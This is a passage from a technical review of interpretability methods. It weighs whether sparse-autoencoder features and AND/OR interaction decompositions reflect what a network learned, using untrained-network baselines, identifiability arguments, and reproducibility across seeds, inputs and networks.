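The soft-frozen version also leaves room to learn, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a rotation of about 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost perpendicular to any given target, and a rotation of that size can bring it to a similarity of 0.6 with the target. The researchers correctly calculate that the chance of reaching a given target exactly is below 10^-315, but an edit may not need an exact match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which by the same reasoning allows a similarity of only about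 0.31 with the target. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Both held up fairly well with much less room to learn, which answers a good part of the objection.

I think the interpretability result is less surprising than the others. The automatic score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder could learn freely in the soft-frozen and frozen-decoder versions. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and only about 30% of the sampled features then scored above 0.7. Interpretability scores can therefore detect a random rule for when features are active, at least on average. But 30% of a dictionary of 73,728 features is about 22,000, so a few dozen persuasive examples are very little evidence.

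The underlying language model had been trained in every version, so even a random rule applied to its activations can pick up something the model learned. The test therefore can't show that the model lacks knowledge, but it does show that common scores can't establish whether the autoencoder has divided that knowledge correctly. The researchers describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They also found that directions barely move in early training, even after reconstruction is nearly as good as it will get, which may help explain why autoencoders with different random starts disagree about many features.

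### Interactions before and during training

The corresponding check for interactions is to compute them for the same network before and after training. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* tracks interactions in image classifiers, small BERT models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes from random weights to the end of training. Before training, most of the total strength is in interactions of medium order, and little is in those of very low or very high order.

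The paper attributes this shape to the number of possible sets at each order. If every interaction is random noise of the same typical size, the total strength at each order is proportional to the number of sets of that order. Ten parts form 10 sets of one part, 45 of two, 120 of three, 210 of four and 252 of five, and then the numbers fall. About 77% of the strength would then lie in orders 4 to 7, and only 17% in orders 1 to 3. If the noise is in the scores instead, larger sets have larger errors and the peak moves from order 5 to order 6, but medium-order interactions still dominate even though the network has learned nothing.

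Training then changes the distribution in two phases. In the first, medium- and high-order interactions weaken until low-order ones dominate. In the second, the network gradually learns higher-order interactions. The second phase begins at about the time the network's error on new examples starts to exceed its training error, a common sign of over-fitting. The network also used interactions of much higher order for a few training examples with deliberately wrong labels, which it could only memorise. So high-order interactions can mean either that a network hasn't learned yet or that it has learned something that won't generalise.

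Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, offer a theory of the two phases. They treat training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's weights, and assume that the noise affecting an interaction has a variance of 2^k σ², where k is its order. Noise makes it costly to rely on an interaction, so the best compromise is to use less than its full effect. For a single interaction considered alone, their formula gives

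effect used = final effect / (1 + 4^k σ²).

| Order k | Share used when σ² = 0.01 | Share used when σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 61% | 99% |
| 5 | 9% | 91% |

When there is a lot of noise, only low-order interactions remain, as at the end of the first phase. As the noise falls, higher-order interactions appear. The theory matches the measured distributions well, but this match is weaker support because Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the best-fitting value of σ² at each stage. The theory explains the sequence in which interactions appear, given the final ones, but doesn't independently show that the network learned those interactions.

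### Whether sparsity separates trained from untrained networks

The change in orders is evidence that training affects interactions, but it doesn't show that a short list of interactions is a sign of training. That depends on how an untrained network behaves when the analyst masks its input.

If an untrained network's scores were independent random numbers, sparsity would distinguish it very well from a trained one. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as salient when it reaches 3% of the average gap between the full and fully masked scores. With ten input parts and random scores, about 1,017 of the 1,023 plain AND interactions would pass that threshold, compared with a few dozen in a typical trained network.

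But an untrained network is a fixed function, which can be smooth. If random weights produce a score that is nearly a weighted sum of the visible parts, the score has at most ten salient interactions, none of which came from training. The medium-order peak suggests that the networks in these experiments weren't that simple before training. It can't show how many salient interactions they had, because Ren and colleagues rescale the strengths at each stage, and a few large interactions can produce the same curve as many small ones.

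The proofs about sparsity don't settle the question either. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* justifies their conditions on the grounds that well-trained networks can use local information to classify partly hidden inputs and are unlikely to learn extremely complex patterns. This is a good reason to expect sparsity after training, but networks that break the conditions can be sparse too. For example, an untrained network breaks one of the conditions if its average score falls steadily as more parts of the input become visible. Reversing the sign of every score would make the network meet that condition without changing the number of salient interactions.

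Sparsity alone is therefore not a reliable test of whether a network has been trained. The distribution of orders is more informative, but the best comparison measures both, using the same inputs, baseline values and search for the AND and OR shares. Twenty or more random networks would be enough for a significance test, and calculating interactions for ten-part inputs takes little compute.

The comparison depends on the threshold for counting an interaction as salient. If masking hardly changes an untrained network's scores, a threshold taken from the trained network would leave the untrained one with no salient interactions, making it look like the sparsest network in the study. A threshold relative to each network's own scores avoids this, but it counts tiny irregularities in the untrained network as much as large effects in the trained one. An analyst should report the counts under both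 thresholds, along with the typical size of each network's scores.

Training on random labels provides another null model, because it keeps the training procedure but removes much of what there is to learn. Li and Zhang trained small networks on data with a growing share of random labels. The interactions still added up to each score, as the formula guarantees, but fewer recurred across inputs, and they pushed the classification less consistently in one direction.

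## Looking for rival decompositions that fit equally well

The argument from Occam's razor refers to *the* short, accurate explanation, as if there could be only one. If several explanations are equally short and accurate but describe different computations, we can't use length and accuracy to determine which computation the network carries out.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it. Suppose a model has the form y = a × b × x, and in the data y is always 6x. The product of a and b must be 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, and more data of the same kind would not rule out either pair. If we assume that a = 2, then b must be 3, so b is identifiable, but only because of the assumption.

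Similarly, AND interactions are identifiable only because the analyst has excluded OR terms in advance. When both kinds were allowed, the "green hand" scores had two equally short explanations.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability by listing the possible explanations of very small networks. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. We know what this network computes, but not how. It might compute "A or B" and "not both" and then combine them, or it might detect "both" and "neither" and output 1 otherwise.

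The researchers searched for explanations in two ways. The first began by looking for circuits, which are subsets of the network's neurons and connections. A circuit passed if it gave the right answer on all the test data when run alone. They then labelled each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and required the label to agree with the neuron's activations, given the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

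In the other search, the researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Suppose the algorithm is "A or B, but not both", and one neuron is supposed to hold the value of "both". The researchers run the network on the input (1, 1) and record that neuron's activation. They then run the network on (1, 0), but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. With "both" set to true, the algorithm outputs 0 instead of 1, so the network must do the same. An explanation passes only if the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap, which is a much stricter requirement than matching outputs without swaps.

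Two explanations counted as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations. In the second search, the researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, and both passed, in a total of 159 placements.

The first total overstates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit from a similar network, and some of them are equivalent. In one labelling, a neuron computes "P or Q", where P is "at least one input is 0" and Q is "both inputs are 0". In another, the same neuron copies P. P is true whenever Q is, so the two labels always give the same value. Counting equivalent labellings once leaves six.

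Those six do disagree. One neuron computes "not both" if the analyst sets the threshold between off and on at an activation of 0.777, but XOR itself if the threshold is 0.987. The neuron seems to have three levels of activation, so an on/off description has to merge two of them, and the network doesn't determine which two.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, have fewer rival explanations than these small networks. But when Méloux and colleagues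 trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

They also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single one out. Even when one circuit is slightly smaller, they doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Judging explanations by usefulness

One response is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which we should judge an explanation by whether it helps us predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions.

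The pragmatic view is sensible for many purposes. An engineer who wants to know which inputs will make a network fail can use any explanation that predicts the failures. But accepting this view means giving up the conclusion of the argument from Occam's razor, because two incompatible sets of terms can both be good explanations, and neither has to be the network's knowledge.

Usefulness also depends on the task. If the same algorithm fits in several places, someone who only wants to influence the output may be able to use any of them, but someone who wants to delete a piece of knowledge needs to know about all of them, because removing one might leave the others working.

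### How far sparse autoencoders disagree

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random values, so an easy way to look for rival decompositions is to train it again from a different start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Pythia-160M, using two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the same activations in the same order. They then used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximise total similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

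Only 42% of the features met this standard. In dictionaries of 131,072 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so even "shared" features may point in different directions. The exact threshold probably matters less than one might expect, because most features had either a close counterpart or nothing much like them.

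Unmatched features can still look convincing. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. An analyst who trained only one autoencoder could not have known that the match was so poor.

Larger dictionaries agreed less, and so did dictionaries that used more features at a time. Autoencoders that penalise the total size of the coefficients (the ReLU type) agreed more than the TopK type. But such agreement isn't enough to show that a method is right. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, gives the same directions every time it runs on the same data, yet few people would conclude that a network computes with those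 directions.

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than as a complete list of the features the model really uses.

More data does make the features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million activations of Gemma-2-2B with reference versions trained on 500 million. They used the same strict standard as Paulo and Belrose:

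| Training activations | Features matched, BatchTopK | Features matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even with 5 million activations, the autoencoder's reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference version's. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost as well as it ever will while nearly all its features are still changing.

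These percentages may overstate how well autoencoders agree in general. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the two autoencoders had started from the same random values. If they did, autoencoders with different starting values would probably agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features from a smaller sample and a larger one become identical as both samples grow. To prove this, they have to assume that training finds the best dictionary and that this dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. The second assumption is identifiability itself. More data can remove disagreements caused by small samples, but it can't narrow several equally good dictionaries down to one.

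### Which features are unstable, and why

Features differ widely in how often they reappear across training runs, which an average rate of agreement doesn't show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

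The unstable features, which failed to reappear, were mostly rare and often concerned spelling, such as words that start with "Tor". Stable ones more often concerned phrases and meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

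Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features come from an ambiguity in the choice of directions. We can locate any point on a flat map by its distances north and east, or equally well by its distances northeast and southeast. To test the idea, they made artificial activations from 80 ordinary features and another 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

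They report a similar result in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the region is large. Its effective size is roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures more directly how far rival dictionaries restate each other. Li compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M from different starting points and found that only 20% of the directions in one dictionary could be fitted by a single direction from another. Li then looked at attribution graphs, which estimate how each feature at one layer affects each feature at the next. Pairing features one to one reproduced 22% of a graph (measured by squared size), while rewriting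 each direction as a combination of a few directions from the other dictionary reproduced 57%.

Counting matching features therefore understates how much the two dictionaries have in common. This supports the claim that autoencoders find something real in the activations. It gives less support to the claim that the individual features are the network's knowledge, because much of what the dictionaries share appears only after recombining the features.

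### When there can be only one efficient dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that all this disagreement is compatible with a single true dictionary. They start from the postulate that activations have an exact sparse description:

f(x) = A z(x).

Here f(x) is the activation for the input x, A is a list of M unit-length directions, and z(x) gives the coefficient of each direction. The coefficients are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero for any input. Peng and colleagues call these M features atomic.

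Two conditions make the description unique. The dictionary must be well behaved, meaning that for some constant γ > 0,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of coefficients v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two different descriptions that each use at most K features then can't give the same activation, because the difference between them has at most 2K nonzero entries and so can't produce zero. The inputs must also be rich. For every choice of K features, there must be inputs that use only those features, with coefficients so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices could contain them all.

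Now suppose that a rival dictionary B, also well behaved, has m features and uses at most k of them for any input. Suppose too that it describes every activation exactly, so that f(x) = B u(x), where u(x) gives the rival's coefficients. Theorem 1 then guarantees that:

- k is at least K, so no rival has shorter descriptions;
- if m = M and k = K, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order;
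- if m is less than M, then k is at least 2K.

For example, if the atomic dictionary has 100,000 features and uses up to 50 at a time, a rival with 99,999 features must use at least 100 on some input.

The first two parts have fairly simple proofs. Any K atomic features span a K-dimensional space, and richness implies that some k of the rival's directions must cover all of it. This takes at least K directions, and if k = K, the two spaces are identical. If two groups of K atomic features share exactly one feature, their spaces meet in a single line, the direction of that feature. When m = M, the rival's corresponding spaces also meet in a line given by one of the rival's own directions, so the rival contains the same feature. The third part needs a longer argument, which shows that if k is less than 2K, every atomic feature can have its own partner in the rival dictionary, so the rival can't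 be smaller.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window every day. They could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree on its own they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". They would have as many words as someone who uses "sidewalk" and "tree", and their descriptions would be longer. The two ordinary words therefore work better when the scenes to be described vary. The same reasoning counts against a merged "red triangle" feature if the network's inputs also include plenty of red things that aren't triangles and triangles that aren't red.

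The theorem doesn't exclude rival dictionaries that have more than M features, or exactly M features but longer descriptions. Nobody knows M or K for a real network, so an analyst can't tell whether the theorem covers a particular autoencoder.

Real autoencoders probably have far fewer features than M, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which an atomic feature is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all features except the m most common. If the data are varied enough and the limit on active features is correct, a nearly optimal dictionary of size m will contain a close match for every feature with

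p ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As dictionaries grow, they should therefore recover more and more of the atomic features, starting with the most common.

### Three predictions and how they did

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from about 90 million texts, and again required a cosine similarity of 0.7 for two directions to match.

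The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary will also appear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts will share features. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across datasets, compared with usually about 1%, and at most 15%, of principal components. The overlap is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the datasets. But PCA is a fairly weak comparison, because small changes in the data can rotate its directions a long way. The average vectors of groups of similar texts would be a harder test, since they might well recur across datasets whether or not atomic features exist.

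The third prediction is that large enough dictionaries will contain both general features and the more specific ones under them. The researchers looked for features that identify the first letters of words, the locations of cities, and the biological groups species belong to. At every level of these hierarchies, the average score was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. For words beginning with "a", a general feature also got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered in the largest ones, as the theory predicts. But this dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more features to be active at a time in the smaller dictionaries, so the original limit may have caused it.

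These results don't contradict Paulo and Belrose as much as they first seem to. Peng and colleagues also trained some of the Gemini autoencoders again from different random starts:

| Dictionary size | Matched after a new random start | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

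At 32,768 features, almost half of the dictionary changes with the random start. The figure of about 70% comes from the dictionary size that did best on this test. But the number of reproducible features rises with each increase in size, though their share falls, as we should expect if larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones that are harder to find.

A sceptic can explain the same table without atomic features. Common patterns give an autoencoder more examples to learn from, so it might find them more consistently whether or not they are atomic. The recovery principle also doesn't specifically predict 70%. If the frequency of the nth most common feature is proportional to 1/n², for example, the number of features the principle guarantees grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that is 64 multiplied by an unknown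 constant, while Peng and colleagues found nearly 3,000. Much lower figures would also have fitted the theory.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Peng and colleagues say that Theorem 1 doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They suggest that its conclusion is so strong that some readers might take it as evidence against the postulate.

The richness condition is very demanding because it requires every combination of active features to be possible. With 100,000 features and up to 50 active at once, there are about 3 × 10^185 combinations, and some are clearly impossible. For example, a word that begins with "ab" always begins with "a", so no input can have the first feature without the second. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the recovery principle for features related in this way, but it guarantees only that the dictionary will have features active on the right inputs,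 and their directions are no longer unique.

The postulate also requires an exact description, while real autoencoders always leave some error. In the tests on GPT-2, the standard autoencoder left about 11% of the variance unexplained. If the missing part has a different structure, the theorem doesn't apply to the activations as a whole. The recovery principle allows for autoencoder error, but it still assumes that an exact sparse description exists.

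### Stable because of the text, or because of the network?

Even a unique dictionary needn't contain anything the network learned. An untrained layer with random weights can preserve the sparse structure of its input. If the resulting directions are well behaved and the inputs are rich, Theorem 1 applies and the layer has a single efficient dictionary.

A regularity in the text can still be encoded knowledge if the network learned it from the text and uses it. But some features might appear in the activations of any network given the same text, even an untrained one. Peng and colleagues' three tests can't rule this out, because they all use trained models. They also found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini dictionary were active on much the same texts as features in the Nemotron one, but this doesn't rule it out either. The two models may have learned the same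 things, or both may reflect the same properties of their input.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights and measured how often its features reappeared. Across a wide range of similarity thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found for Pythia. Reproducibility therefore distinguished a trained network from an untrained one here, which the description scores could not be relied on to do.

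This is good evidence that text and an autoencoder aren't enough to produce stable features, but it comes from only one model. The result may also have another explanation. A random network may contain sparse information about its input that the autoencoder fails to find consistently, and training might make that information easier to find without adding to it. It would help to run Peng and colleagues' tests on embedding models with random weights. If around 70% of the features persisted there too, the persistence found in trained models would not be evidence of learning.

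## Checking that components recur across inputs and networks

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network often produces different features. Researchers who study interactions think their own components recur more consistently, and this is their main argument that the components are not artefacts. If an interaction were only a by-product of one calculation, there would be no reason to expect the same set of parts to have a large effect in another picture, or in another network trained for the same task. Sparsity makes a chance match less likely, because two unrelated lists of a few dozen interactions, out of about a thousand candidates, would have little in common.

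### The tests from 2023

Li and Zhang designed the tests that later work still uses. To find out whether inputs of one category share interactions, they list the salient interactions of each input and put the k most frequent ones into a dictionary. They then calculate each input's coverage, which is the share of its salient interactions that are in the dictionary, and average it over inputs. If 30 of an input's 40 salient interactions are in the dictionary, its coverage is 75%.

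With a salience threshold of 10% of the largest effect, Li and Zhang found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones. At a threshold of 5%, they needed dictionaries of 40 to 150. In every motorbike example they show, the combination of the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame raised the score.

They also gave the same input to two networks and measured what share of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. The overlap was between 0.5 and 0.95, while random sets of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 0.05. The higher figures apply only to the first network's strongest interactions. For two image classifiers trained to recognise the digit 3, the overlap was 0.61 when the first network's threshold for salience was 5% of its largest effect, 0.77 at 10% and 0.95 at 30%. The second network's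 threshold stayed at 5%.

The last test is whether an interaction pushes the classification in a consistent direction. Li and Zhang take the inputs in which the interaction is salient and compute the share in which its effect has the more common sign. The average share, weighted by how often each interaction is salient, was usually above 0.8. Chance is higher than 0.5 because the measure always counts the majority. With random signs, the expected share is 1 for an interaction that is salient in one input, 0.75 for two inputs, 0.62 for ten and 0.54 for a hundred. The weighting reduces the influence of rare interactions, so 0.8 is probably well above chance, but the same average computed with shuffled signs would make this easier to judge.

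### When recurrence fails

Unlike the exact fit, these tests can fail, and Li and Zhang looked for cases where they do. Their results show that recurrence depends on how much there is to learn. Training on random labels lowered both coverage and sign consistency. For a small network that works out an indoor location from wireless signals, they also replaced each input x with (1 − δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength, and both measures fell as δ rose.

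In a third case, Li and Zhang created an easy shortcut by recolouring a set of pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on these pictures reached 100% accuracy, and interactions between several parts made up a much smaller share of the total effect than in networks trained on the originals. That share measures how complex the interactions are, not how often they recur. Recurrence may well have stayed high, since a blue patch can raise the score in every picture, but it would be wrong to take this as a sign that the network recognises wings and beaks.

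A network trained with random labels can memorise a wrongly labelled example. It has then learned something from data and uses it, so an interaction that appears only in that example can still be encoded knowledge. Failure to recur is therefore a reason to doubt a component, but it doesn't prove that the component is an artefact.

### Faces, motorbikes and chance

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the dictionary test on 50 photographs of people wearing glasses and 100 three-dimensional motorbikes, each divided into nine parts. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in the faces and 68.7% of those in the motorbikes.

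Nine parts give 1,024 AND and OR candidates, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 9.8%. This baseline is too low because the researchers chose the most frequent interactions and don't describe testing that choice on a separate set of inputs. Even if salience were random, some interactions would be salient more often by chance.

If each input had 40 salient interactions drawn at random, 50 faces would give 2,000 occurrences, or about two per candidate. The 100 most frequently drawn candidates would account for about 460 of those occurrences.

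| Inputs | Reported coverage | Random dictionary | Most frequent 100, if salience were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 faces | 83.0% | 9.8% | about 23% |
| 100 motorbikes | 68.7% | 9.8% | about 19% |

The reported figures are still far above chance. The order of the interactions could make a bigger difference. Nine parts can be taken singly or in 36 pairs, so there are only 90 AND and OR candidates of order 1 or 2. A dictionary of 100 could hold all of them, and would then cover every low-order interaction in every input even if no pair recurred more than any other. If 25 of an input's 40 salient interactions were of low order, coverage would be at least 62.5%, which isn't far below the figure for motorbikes.

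Whether this is realistic depends on how the salient interactions are distributed over orders. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that well-trained networks have most of their interaction strength at low orders. Zhou and colleagues counted salient plain AND interactions instead of measuring strength, and found more of them at middle orders. There are 252 candidates of order 4, so a dictionary of 100 could hold at most 40% of them. If most salient interactions were of that order, a coverage of 83% would be much more impressive.

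A fair baseline would keep each input's number of AND and OR interactions at each order, choose the sets of input parts at random, and rebuild the dictionary. A stricter baseline would also keep how often each part appears. In a network that detects glasses, for example, almost any interaction involving the eyes might be salient, so only coverage above the stricter baseline would be evidence for particular combinations.

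### Why the parts have to match

People had marked the same nine parts in every face, including the eyes, nose, cheeks and hair. Some matching of this kind is necessary. If a computer numbered the patches of each photograph, patches 3 and 7 might show an eye and the mouth in one picture and two pieces of background in another, so an interaction between them would mean different things in the two pictures.

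But the matching also supplies knowledge the network may not have. The test shows that the network responds similarly to left eyes once a person has found them, but not that the network itself divides faces into eyes, noses and cheeks. The matching also makes the inputs more alike, because they all belong to one category and have the same parts in much the same arrangement.

Li and Zhang's test on finished games of tic-tac-toe is an extreme example. They used only boards on which crosses had filled the middle row, so the same three squares decided every game. This is a reasonable way to check whether a network has learned that row. Using boards with all eight winning lines would probably have required a larger dictionary.

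Li and Zhang also tried dividing faces automatically into regions of similar pixels. The interactions were still sparse, and Li and Zhang report that the same ones recurred, but they support this with example pictures and give no coverage figure. The dictionary test is even harder to apply to language, because two sentences rarely have parts that correspond. The 2026 evidence on language models therefore comes from giving two models the same sentence.

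### Agreement between networks

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained, and Microsoft's Phi-4 with a retrained Qwen model. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient and had the same sign in both models. Interactions of orders 1 and 2 were shared most often, and there were too few of orders 8 to 10 to support a conclusion. The researchers explained only tokens that both models ranked first, so the comparison covered only cases in which the models already agreed.

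A more demanding test compares networks trained on different data. To find which of a network's interactions would generalise, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, trained a second network on the test data, because searching many test inputs for each interaction would have taken too much computation. They count an interaction as generalisable if the second network, given the same input, also has it as a salient interaction with the same sign.

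For the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues split a set of training photographs into two halves and trained one VGG-16 image classifier on each:

| Interactions of the first network | Share of their effect that the second network shares |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| All positive interactions | 42.7% |
| All negative interactions | 31.6% |

More than half of the total effect therefore comes from interactions that the other network doesn't share. These may be artefacts, or the network may have learned them from its own half of the photographs. The researchers trained the networks for 256 passes through the data, well into over-fitting, so the networks probably memorised a good deal. Cheng and colleagues found that the interactions added by over-fitting are mostly of middle order, like those of an untrained network.

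Zhang and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions generalise better. Zhou and colleagues had found the same with a different measure. For each order, they averaged every interaction over the training inputs and again over the test inputs. They then divided the sum of the smaller average from each pair by the sum of the larger, keeping positive and negative effects separate, so identical averages would give a ratio of 1. The ratio fell as the order rose.

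Random errors in the scores could also contribute to this pattern, because they affect large sets more. A sixth-order interaction has four times the standard error of a second-order one, so it would recur less reliably even if both networks used it.

Chance agreement also varies with order. If eight of ten single parts have salient positive effects in the second network, a positive first-order effect chosen at random would count as shared 80% of the time. At order 6 there are 420 AND and OR candidates, and if five of them have salient positive effects, the chance of a match is about 1%. Sharing a third of the effect at order 6 could therefore be much stronger evidence than sharing 70% at order 1.

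Some evidence from the same laboratory counts against the idea that good networks converge on the same interactions. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, compared pairs of image classifiers with similar accuracy. For each test image, they computed the average order of each network's interactions, weighted by strength. Each network in a pair relied on complex, high-order interactions for a mostly different set of images.

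The overlap was much greater when both networks had the same early layers, copied from a third trained network. Copying a single layer was enough, even when the two networks then trained on different images. Two networks, such as models adapted from the same original, can therefore behave alike because they share layers rather than because the task led them to the same solution. The experiment covered only average order, though, so the networks could still have had many simple interactions in common.

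### Methods that search for agreement

Some of the agreement between networks comes from the way researchers extract the interactions. Chen and colleagues began with a problem in the usual search for the AND and OR shares with the smallest total size. They ran it twice on the same network and the same sentence, with different random starting values, and compared the hundred largest interactions of each type:

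| Network | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

A sentence with ten selected words has 1,024 candidates of each type, so two random lists of a hundred would overlap by 9.8% on average. The lowest overlap is barely above that.

The total size is a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, so it is convex and all its local minima are equally good. Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the search finds different local minima therefore can't be quite right. Either many splits tie for the smallest total or the search stopped too early. The hundred largest interactions probably also include many small ones whose ranking hardly matters. Even so, much of each list came from the starting values rather than the network, which makes those interactions artefacts.

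Their solution is to extract interactions from several networks at once. For each set of parts, the new search mainly penalises the largest effect found in any of the networks. Suppose "not good" has an effect of 3 in the first network, and the search could assign an effect of 2 in the second network either to "not good" or to another set that has no effect in the first. The usual penalty would rise by 2 either way. The new one would rise by 2 for the other set but stay the same for "not good", because 3 is still the largest effect for that set. A smaller penalty on all the effects keeps the lists short.

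With this method, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions in one example, compared with 16 under the usual method. The increase isn't independent evidence that the shared interactions are real, because the search rewards agreement. But if several splits fit a network equally well, an analyst who wants to compare networks can sensibly choose the splits that make them comparable. The search is also limited in how much agreement it can create, since each network's interactions still have to match its own scores.

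The 2026 comparison of language models used this method, and the test with two halves of a dataset defines shared interactions in the same way. Both sets of percentages therefore probably overstate how much separate extractions would agree. Li and Zhang found overlaps before the joint search existed, so recurrence doesn't depend entirely on it. Reporting the overlap of plain AND interactions, which involve no search, would help, as would running the joint search on a trained network paired with an untrained one. Any agreement between those two networks would come from the method or from properties that both have without training.

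### Why a component might recur

Sceptics can say that interactions recur only because the data are regular. This objection is weak if the networks learned the regularity, since networks gain knowledge by learning regularities from data. It is stronger if the inputs are so similar that any function would give similar outputs for them. Even an untrained network could produce similar tables of scores, with similar interactions, for 50 very similar faces.

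Recurrence across inputs needs to be compared with untrained networks, because it can appear without training. Recurrence across networks is less likely to appear that way. If two networks have independent random weights, an effect that is positive in one will be positive in the other only about half the time. Consistent agreement in sign between separately trained networks is therefore good evidence that training produced it.

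Recurrence rules out accidents of one input or one training run, but not artefacts that the method produces systematically. For example, the corrective +2 that the AND formula assigned to the two negative adjectives in a film review would appear with the same sign in every review with two such adjectives, and in every network that follows the same rule, so it would pass all of Li and Zhang's tests. The effects of black patches on the tumour classifier could recur across scans for a similar reason.

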